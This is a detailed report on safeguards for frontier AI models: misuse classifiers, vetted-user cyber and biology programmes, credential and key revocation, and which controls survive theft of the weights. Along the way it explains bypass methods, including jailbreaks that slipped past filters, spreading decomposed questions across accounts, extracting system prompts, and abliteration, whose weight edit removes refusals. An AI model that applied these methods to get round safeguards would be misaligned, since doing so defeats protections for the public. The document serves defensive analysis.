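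The leak appears to have been minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, described the prompts as supporting defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Even so, the filter failed to stop behaviour it was supposed to block.

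The main practical advantage of a separate filter is that a provider can repair it quickly without retraining the model. By 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, without having to retrain Fable 5. Adjusting a threshold is even faster, but a careful rewrite takes longer, as with the biology rules, which took several weeks. However, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

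Such a repair also can't undo what an attacker has already learned, and it works only on techniques that the company knows about. This is why offline review and rewards for reporting jailbreaks matter. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale to help companies decide which reports are urgent. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating.

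Another advantage of separate filters over refusal training is that persuading the model doesn't turn them off. When a researcher posted what he described as a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, and that the classifiers were still running.

### Harmless questions that add up

Decomposition attacks are harder to stop because each harmless-looking question may be one the filter should allow. An exchange classifier can detect the pattern within a single conversation, but not if the attacker spreads the questions across several accounts or puts some of them to another company's model.

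The 2025 red-teamers had some of their best results with a related approach, rewording the target questions to look innocent. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, because they were long and earned points for side information. That is plausible, but it also means that the scoring could not reliably distinguish general knowledge from practical help.

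A developer can respond by blocking the sub-questions too, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and virology, though this will also turn away researchers. It can also search its logs for questions that look harmless individually but worrying together. This search works better when accounts belong to identified people.

Attackers also have to get through every stage of a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful red-teamer. If a project needed detailed answers at ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. It probably underestimates experts, who can divide up a problem well and fill in a missing step themselves. An amateur is more likely to get stuck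 or assemble the answers wrongly.

### A filter weaker than the model

Companies want filters to be fast and cheap, so they usually make them much smaller than the model they protect. Wybitul warns that this creates a capability gap, because a strong model may interpret a disguised request that a weak filter can't. The gap could widen as models improve.

However, disguises can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two worried the team because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

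Larger classifiers are also more robust. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that robustness improved steadily with size. A company can afford to run a larger classifier that reads only a small share of the traffic, as in the two-step system.

The probe also narrows the gap by using the protected model's own activations. If the model has decoded a request to answer it, those activations may contain some trace of the meaning, even when a smaller model couldn't read the text. The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. Wybitul proposes going further by having the model's own gated expert modules signal when it draws on restricted knowledge, but he has not yet tested this.

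On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A misuse filter that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for a stronger one, even if it lets through the same share of attacks, because each successful attack gives the user more dangerous help.

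## How do vetted-user programmes decide who gets cyber and biology capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic check who applicants are, what work they do and how well they protect their accounts, and they ask for more evidence when the work is riskier. In cybersecurity, individuals can get looser safeguards for defensive tasks such as analysing malware, but only organisations can apply for the tiers meant for simulated attacks. Each company has separate arrangements for biology.

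Both companies revised their rules repeatedly during 2026. The tiers described here are those in force at the start of December.

### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI started with a pilot in February 2026, when its strongest cyber model was GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company verified users' identities and loosened its safeguards for those who passed. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

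In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to go through further checks. Users in the highest tier could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests than the ordinary model. OpenAI says it can also examine compiled software for flaws or malware without the source code.

OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. The Blue tier is for defensive work, and the Red tier adds authorised attacks and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key for signing in. Organisations describe their security work and how they want to use the models. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

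Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, users must also switch it on themselves. Blue loosens the safeguards on many general models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Organisations with Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced specialised model.

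By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

### Anthropic's cyber tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own products, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. In June it added 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* quotes Anthropic as saying it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

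A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave a wider group looser filters on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the requirements for each tier. The table compares these requirements with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
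|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity and planned use; a security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on many general models for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Separate approval, with stronger verification | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; specialised cyber models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration; account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
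| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of past security work; background checks on staff | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Proof of authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Smaller firms with neither need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about their services and evidence of recent work.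 An organisation testing its own systems must confirm that someone with authority over them approves each test in advance.

Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), extortion and physical damage. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards in place even for Red users. Both companies monitor approved users for misuse, and Anthropic normally requires its approved users to let it retain their data for this purpose.

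### Looser filters or a different model

A company can unlock a capability by relaxing the filters around a model or by offering a second model with different training. Anthropic's cyber programme takes the first approach. Mythos 5.2, offered to vetted users, and Fable 5.2, offered to the public, share one underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards.

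Filters can also separate one tier from another. Help Net Security reported that in the test of simulated cyber operations, Claude Opus 5.5 completed four of 50 attempts with Defense Access, whose filters blocked the other 46 at some point. It completed 34 with Red Team Access and none with the public filters. The test consisted of multistage attacks, so it shows that the Defense Access filters stop most offensive work, but it doesn't measure how often they interrupt the defensive work they are supposed to allow.

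OpenAI uses both approaches, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests. The first was for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered to help detect the flaw instead. With the looser safeguards for verified users, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second was to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5 refused even for a verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test service and reported details of its operating system.

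OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. Further training is useful because a model may have learned to refuse a request that the outside filter would allow. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes Daybreak's original division, in which Blue users got GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards and Red users got specialised models. Red has since expanded to include looser safeguards on the general models.

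Changing filters is more flexible than training a separate permissive model. The company can set filters by account and offer vetted users its newest model without training another version. OpenAI has had to produce new cyber models as its general ones improved, and its most advanced cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, is now behind the GPT-6.2 generation. A separate permissive model also gives the company a second set of weights to protect from theft.

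### Access to results only

Companies can let more people benefit from a powerful model by giving them its results without letting them write prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Since August, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model for an exploit.

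OpenAI similarly reaches customers through security companies. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that access to the models stays with the approved partner, which agrees the limits of each job with its customer and reviews the findings. Anthropic allows comparable services but approves each one separately. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

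This arrangement suits a hospital or water company that wants its systems repaired but has nobody to run a cyber model. It works less well for researchers whose methods don't fit a ready-made tool. It also depends on customers scanning only their own code, because an attacker could use a list of unrepaired flaws too.

### Biology programmes

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-sciences research. In May 2026, it launched Rosalind Biodefense to sponsor access for trusted developers working on defences against biological threats. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications for free use of the model in work such as detecting outbreaks, modelling how diseases spread and developing medical countermeasures. Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and small or medium-sized teams can apply from any country, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense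 to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*.

OpenAI also has an application form for trusted access to its models for biology research. Applicants must declare that their information is accurate and agree to cover third-party claims if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. This potential liability gives institutions a financial reason to monitor who uses their access.

Anthropic opened its biology programme later. In August, it still restricted professional biology research to its Opus models and had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme developed with the US government. By November, researchers could apply for advanced capabilities, including Mythos 5.2, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic approves cyber and biology access separately, so the biology filters still apply to a penetration tester with Red Team Access.

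Verification doesn't always bring looser safeguards. Anthropic's August announcement also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Laboratory heads at universities or nonprofit institutions had to verify their positions to qualify, but the plan left the biology filters in place.

### When the US government chose the customers

For a short time in June 2026, the US government helped decide who could use the newest models. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers, who numbered about 20.

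Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration would let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which it had suspended along with Mythos two weeks earlier, remained unavailable.

OpenAI complied but said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. It expected to release the model more widely within weeks. Anthropic welcomed the partial release and said it would keep working with the government to expand access and bring back Fable.

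The legal process was unclear. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished developing the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political appointees were choosing companies one by one without a law or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings about Fable and saw no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose.

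The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol was temporary, and OpenAI now offers the model with standard safeguards to users outside Daybreak. But the government still helps review every new application for Specialized Access in Anthropic's programme.

### Wide access or a short list?

OpenAI argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on clear criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time so that both small and large defenders could qualify. It added that software was already full of flaws and that attackers were experimenting with existing models. In February it had predicted that many companies would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, some with downloadable weights. If so, denying its model to a legitimate defender would do little to stop attackers.

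Anthropic argued that a short list gave the makers of widely used software time to repair their products before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. Each repair would protect everyone who used the product. In June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of models like Mythos.

CyberScoop reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, and the total across all severities had reached at least 129,000 by July. These figures are good evidence that the partners used the model heavily, but they don't show how many flaws the partners repaired, or whether a larger group would have repaired more without helping attackers. The benefit of a head start also shrinks as competitors catch up, and in June Anthropic expected them to have similar models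 within six to twelve months.

The two companies' policies have since moved closer together. In May, CyberScoop described Daybreak as a more open alternative to the tightly restricted Mythos. By December, Anthropic was more generous in one respect, because individuals with Defense Access could use Mythos 5.2 with loosened filters, while individuals with Daybreak Blue still had the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's users could not necessarily do more, since Defense Access still blocks most offensive work and nobody has published a direct comparison of the two tiers.

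### Who counts as a defender?

Selective access gives private AI companies power over the cybersecurity profession. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with a stronger model may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. Axios also noted that the AI companies have a commercial interest in selective access, which lets them sell powerful models while keeping the most worrying abilities away from the public.

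OpenAI uses objective criteria and states that buying its services doesn't guarantee access. But some of the criteria, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity, still require judgement. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The companies also differ over who is a suitable user. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass on the capabilities or use them for another purpose. OpenAI's approved users include defence and law-enforcement organisations.

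The June episode showed that the objection remains even when government makes the choice. Trahan complained about unexplained choices, which a company can make as easily as an official can. Published criteria help, but they would be more convincing if rejected applicants could appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, which helps those who have found better evidence, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

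### Small and foreign defenders

Glasswing's first partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The June expansion reached organisations in 15 countries, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

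Smaller defenders have more options than they did in April. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, and anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review their own code. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help. It gave priority to organisations with few security staff, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

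Money solves only part of the problem. A two-person testing firm may be skilled but lack the certificates, staff checks and managed equipment that the higher tiers require. Independent researchers can't apply for those tiers, even with a long record of reporting serious flaws.

Foreign defenders face additional obstacles. OpenAI's subsidies began in the United States, with plans to include partner countries later. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates, and whether someone could divert its access or force it to hand access over. This concern is reasonable when a firm's government could demand its credentials. But these criteria can also exclude an honest hospital or power company because of its location, and it must still defend its systems against attackers who may have other models.

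### Can identity show intent?

A passport and a professional record can show who someone is and what they have done, but they don't prove how that person will use a model. An approved tester may later turn malicious, or someone else may be using the account.

The effect of such mistakes depends on how far the company loosens its filters. In the earlier hypothetical service, 100 of the ten million daily requests were malicious and the filter missed five. Suppose that each malicious request comes from a different person, that all 100 people apply for access and that the company wrongly approves five of them. If approved users face no filter, then

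malicious requests that succeed = 5 + 0.05 × 95 ≈ 10

Five of the successful malicious requests come from approved users, and the rest get past the ordinary filter. The company has spared its approved professionals many false alarms, but it has also nearly doubled the number of malicious requests that succeed.

It makes sense to keep some filters on for approved users, because a malicious person with Defense Access would then still have trouble getting help with a full attack. Identity checks also deter some people, since investigators can trace misuse to a named person or company. The checks also make it harder for users who lose access to return under a new name.

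It is harder to tell whether a particular test has permission. A genuine penetration tester could still aim the model at a system whose owner never agreed. Anthropic asks for confirmation that testing teams get permission, and both companies' rules limit users to systems they are authorised to test. OpenAI has said that wider access requires more confidence about which systems people are targeting. The service could check a signed list of permitted targets before the model acts, but this would be awkward in an investigation where the relevant systems aren't known in advance.

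### The privacy cost

Applicants also give up some privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the usual filters.

A security team's prompts may be more sensitive than the identity documents, since the prompts could describe unrepaired flaws or contain a client's private code. By default, Anthropic's programme also requires that people be able to review conversations its automated systems flag.

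The companies reply that they can't safely loosen the filters without seeing what users then do. That is a strong argument for monitoring the riskiest work, but a weaker one for monitoring someone who only wants to analyse malware and keeps setting off false alarms. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the monitored data on cloud systems they control. This is more likely to help large companies than independent researchers, who would still have to choose between handing over their data and working with the public filters.

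## What happens when a key or credential gets out?

If an approved user's login leaks, the company running the model can cancel it within minutes, but nobody can cancel a leaked permutation key for published weights, because anyone with the key and the weights can keep using them on a private machine. The same is true of a password that unlocks a published model, and of a removable module once an outsider has a copy.

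The table follows each kind of secret through its life. Rotation means replacing a secret, and revocation means making the old one stop working.

| Stage | Prompt password | Permutation key | Removable module | Account credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Before the developer trains the lock | Before pre-training | During training | When the company approves a user |
| Storage | Training data, prompts and chat logs | A small file of swaps | A file of weights | The user's device, with a record at the company |
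| Distribution | Same string for all authorised users | Same key for everyone in a tier | None, if the company hosts the model | One for each user |
| Use | In each prompt | When the model loads | When the service switches it on | At sign-in and with later requests |
| Rotation | More fine-tuning | Another pre-training run | Training another module | A new login, at almost no cost |
| Revocation | Only on the company's own servers | Only on the company's own servers | Only on the company's own servers | Immediate |

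### The Mythos access incident

Accounts are the easiest to revoke, but the company first has to notice that something is wrong. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and one anonymous person. A handful of people in a private online forum had got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since.

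Slashdot's post of the same title has a longer extract. Bloomberg's source had worked for one of Anthropic's contractors and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. The group reached Mythos by combining this access with a guess about where the company hosted it. According to the source, the group's members liked trying out unreleased models and meant no harm. They avoided cybersecurity prompts and kept to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

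According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's computer environment. It had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April, when *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was published. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the vendor's identity and the full scope of the access were unclear. The April reports also did not establish whether anyone else had used the same route.

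The claim that the group did nothing harmful deserves some caution, because it comes from the person whose access the group used. Anthropic could check the claim against its logs because the model ran on its own service. If the group had used a leaked key to run a downloaded model, there would have been no such logs.

Jake Williams, a security analyst quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that a model as dangerous as Anthropic described should have had much better detection of unusual activity. The criticism is reasonable, but monitoring for cyberattacks would probably not flag somebody building websites. A simpler safeguard is for the service to check each request against a list of models the account may use, regardless of the prompt. Published reports don't establish whether the contractor's permission was too broad or the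 service failed to enforce its limits.

### Fast but blunt revocation

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the company as saying that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If it had published the weights, the order could have stopped new downloads from Anthropic but not the use of existing copies.

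Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't identify the foreign nationals covered by the order. A company can revoke access selectively only if it has already recorded the relevant fact, such as a user's employer, country or approved project. After the order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed controls for checking nationality. Such records make revocation more precise but further reduce users' privacy.

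Revoking a login doesn't undo earlier use. Someone who has already used it to obtain a working exploit keeps the exploit, so the time between a leak and its discovery matters more than the few minutes revocation takes.

### Leaked passwords and modules

A prompt password is easy to leak by accident. It appears in many training examples and in every authorised request, so anyone who stores those prompts also stores the password. SudoLM puts its key in the system prompt, which a company can hide from its customers, but attackers can sometimes get a model to repeat that prompt.

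A company hosting a password-locked model could fine-tune it to accept a new password. The training would need examples of the model refusing requests that contain the old password, since it might otherwise respond to both. A serving-time gate, in which ordinary software rejects any request containing the old password, would be quicker. Neither fix changes copies that people have already downloaded.

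A company can keep a removable module on its servers and switch it on for approved users, who can leak only their logins and the answers they receive. But a partner who wants to run the full model privately needs a copy of the module, and could leak it. A module from the 800-million-parameter GRAM model would take up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The damage from a leaked module depends on whether outsiders also have the core model. If the developer has published the core, the module restores the capability on every downloaded copy. If the core is still private, the module can't do much by itself. Once both parts are out, training a replacement module doesn't help, because the old module still works with the old core.

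El Feghali and colleagues argue that sending modules securely to users becomes impractical as models grow and the number of tiers increases. A permutation key is small, which makes it easier to deliver but also easier for an authorised user to pass on.

### Why a new permutation key needs a new model

If the key to a published model leaks, the developer could try to choose another list of swaps and fine-tune the model until it works in the new arrangement. El Feghali's group tried something similar with a 180-million-parameter model that had not been trained with a key. After the swaps, its error on English text rose above 5.0, compared with about 3.1 for a tiered model of the same size using its key. Fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens of Spanish repaired only some of the damage.

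Replacing the key therefore requires repeating pre-training. For the group's 650-million-parameter model, pre-training took about three and a half days on eight H100 chips. A large commercial model would need far more time and hardware.

Even then, the developer would have a second model with a second key, and the leaked key would open every copy of the first. Users might move to the new model because it was better, but an attacker would have no reason to switch as long as the old one was good enough for the attack.

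Spare keys might make it faster to replace a model whose key has leaked. The developer could pre-train a model with several keys, save a copy before adding any restricted ability, and then teach the ability through one key. If that key leaked, the developer could return to the saved copy, teach the ability through another key and publish the result. In the three-key experiment, teaching each language took 2 billion tokens, compared with 18 billion for pre-training. But pre-training with three keys took about 16 hours instead of 12, and each spare key occupies another 5% of the parameters. Nobody has tested spare keys for this purpose, and they would not disable the old file.

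Wang and colleagues designed a lock whose key is the set of weights missing from the file. This makes new keys much easier to produce, but it doesn't revoke old ones either. Updates change only those weights, so a former customer can write last month's values into this month's file and get last month's model, fully working but without the improvements that come with the new key. Wang and colleagues leave protecting the keys to trusted hardware.

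### Who leaked it?

Leaks become more likely as more people hold a secret. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable. A hypothetical example shows why. If 3,000 people hold the same key, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, then

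chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With 100 holders, the chance would be about 10%.

When everyone in a tier has the same key, a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. Any of the 3,000 authorised users could have done it, and the developer has no record of use because they run the model on their own machines. The developer also can't cut off the leaker while keeping the key working for everyone else.

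Separate keys for each user would make a leak traceable, but the Tiered Language Model has keys only for tiers. Extending its multi-key design to individuals would quickly use up the model's parameters, because each key controls a separate 5% of them. Ten users' keys would take up half the model, and 20 would leave no shared weights. Smaller keys would allow more users, but El Feghali's group found that the keyed arrangement learned Spanish less well when the key was smaller.

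The developer would also have to teach the same ability through each key in turn. While training one arrangement, the published method adds a penalty for changes in the ordinary behaviour of every arrangement, and another for changes in each restricted ability that the model has already learned. For N keys, the total number of penalties across all the training stages is

N(N + 1) + N(N − 1)/2

That is 15 for three keys and 155 for ten. Anyone who applied for access after pre-training would have to take over a spare key or wait for the next model.

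Individual passwords would be easier to add, because a model can learn to respond to several. But Greenblatt's group found that separate passwords for separate subjects weakened the lock, and individual passwords might do the same. With modules, the developer could mark each partner's copy with small, harmless changes that are hard to notice. The developer could then trace a leaked copy to the partner who received it, unless that partner had removed the mark by fine-tuning or by comparing copies with someone else. None of the language-model locks described so far provides a tested way to give each user a separate key to published weights.

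Separate accounts are much better for tracing leaks, since the service can log which login made each request. The log still doesn't necessarily identify the person, because someone may have stolen the login or borrowed it from a colleague. Outsiders may also have trouble judging an accusation. In June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan reported that the evidence for this was unclear, and that Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in talks with it.

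### Which standard practices transfer?

NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to limit how long they use each cryptographic key, restrict and record who has access to it, and plan for a leak. This advice also makes sense for keys to AI models, but some of the usual methods for following it don't work when the key rearranges or restores weights.

**Hardware storage.** A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and performs operations with it. A bank's server can send a payment to the device for signing without reading the key, so an intruder who controls the server can't copy the key. This works because signing takes very little computation.

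To keep a permutation key secret, the protected hardware would have to run the entire rearranged model. If it only stored the key and passed the rearranged weights to an ordinary chip, the machine's owner could compare those weights with the published file. Both would contain the same values in different places, so matching them would reveal the key. A removable module in ordinary memory is even easier to steal, because a thief can copy it.

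Large models can run inside protected hardware. Wang and colleagues cite Google's Private AI Compute, which runs models such as Gemini in protected areas of Google's own chips. Such hardware would be harder to rely on at a customer's site, where the customer physically controls the machine. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody breaks the hardware, so their results don't show how well it would protect a key there.

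**Splitting a key among holders.** An organisation can divide a key so that no single employee can use or leak it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the developer treats the key as a number K, picks a secret random number a, and gives each holder one share:

share(x) = K + a · x (mod p)

Here x is the holder's number, p is a prime larger than K, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. With K = 42, a = 13 and p = 101, the first three holders receive 55, 68 and 81. The first and third can subtract their shares to get 26, which is twice a, so a is 13 and K is 55 − 13 = 42. One holder alone learns nothing about K, because every possible K fits that share for some value of a.

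Shamir's method works for any file, including a permutation key or a module, if the developer first breaks it into numbers. It is more reliable than giving each person part of the list of swaps, because it has a mathematical proof of its security. Incomplete keys recovered almost nothing in El Feghali's experiment, but that experiment tested only one attack. Shamir's method is well suited to a developer's backup copy but gives less protection in daily use, because the holders have to put the key back together before the model can run.

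**Short-lived credentials.** Many online services issue a token that expires after an hour or a day, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless. Keys held in weights can't expire this way, because a published file has no reliable clock and a user who runs it privately can remove any software that checks the date. A developer can make access expire only by keeping the key or module on its own server, or inside hardware that must be reauthorized periodically.

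Phishing-resistant login protects people from fake websites that trick them into giving up a secret. A physical security key signs a one-time challenge tied to the site's address, so a signature made for a fake site doesn't work on the real one. Companies can use this to protect accounts, including those from which authorised users download a permutation key. But after downloading the permutation key, a user can send it to anyone. A stronger login also wouldn't have prevented the Mythos incident as Bloomberg's source described it, because the contractor was using genuine access.

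## What is left of each control after the weights are stolen?

Classifiers, access tiers and logs stop working as soon as a thief runs the stolen model on another machine. Refusal training and password locks remain in the stolen weights, but brief fine-tuning can remove them. A capability may stay unavailable if it depends on a permutation key or a removed module that the thief didn't also take. Researchers have tested these two methods only on small models, against attackers with modest resources.

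A thief with a complete copy of the weights can run and fine-tune the model in private. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organisation, the thief needs only two other things, which are computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together). RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

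| Control | Is it in the stolen copy? | What the thief needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, tiers and logs | No | Nothing |
| Refusal training | Yes | Free software or brief fine-tuning |
| Prompt password | Yes | The password, or some good examples |
| Permutation key | Yes, unless the weights are already rearranged | The key, or a better attack than those tested so far |
| Removed module | Yes, if the thief took a copy without the module | The module, or enough text to teach the subject again |

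### Filters and refusals

Research on open-weight models is a good guide to theft, because a thief can do the same things with the weights as someone who downloads them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has a model can trivially disable filters outside it. These include probes that read the model's activations, because a probe is separate code that the thief can leave out.

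Refusals take slightly more work to remove. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview with RAND that her team recently studied several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in capability to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

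A method called abliteration removes refusals without any fine-tuning. Refusal training leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's activity when it reads a harmful request. Someone can find the pattern by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights to cancel it. If r is a list of numbers describing the direction of the pattern, scaled to length 1, and W is a table of weights that adds to the model's internal signal, the edited table is

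W′ = W − r rᵀ W

After the edit, W can no longer add anything in the direction of r. The method needs a list of harmful requests but no answers to them.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported on a test of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for refusing to help terrorists, and its abliterated version scored about 3. Every abliterated model failed the test. The score measures whether a model gives the user what they asked for, so it shows that the refusals were gone but is only weak evidence of how useful the answers would be.

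Guerra also stressed that getting information from a model is only a small step towards a biological attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials and make, test and release the agent. This argument applies less to hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself.

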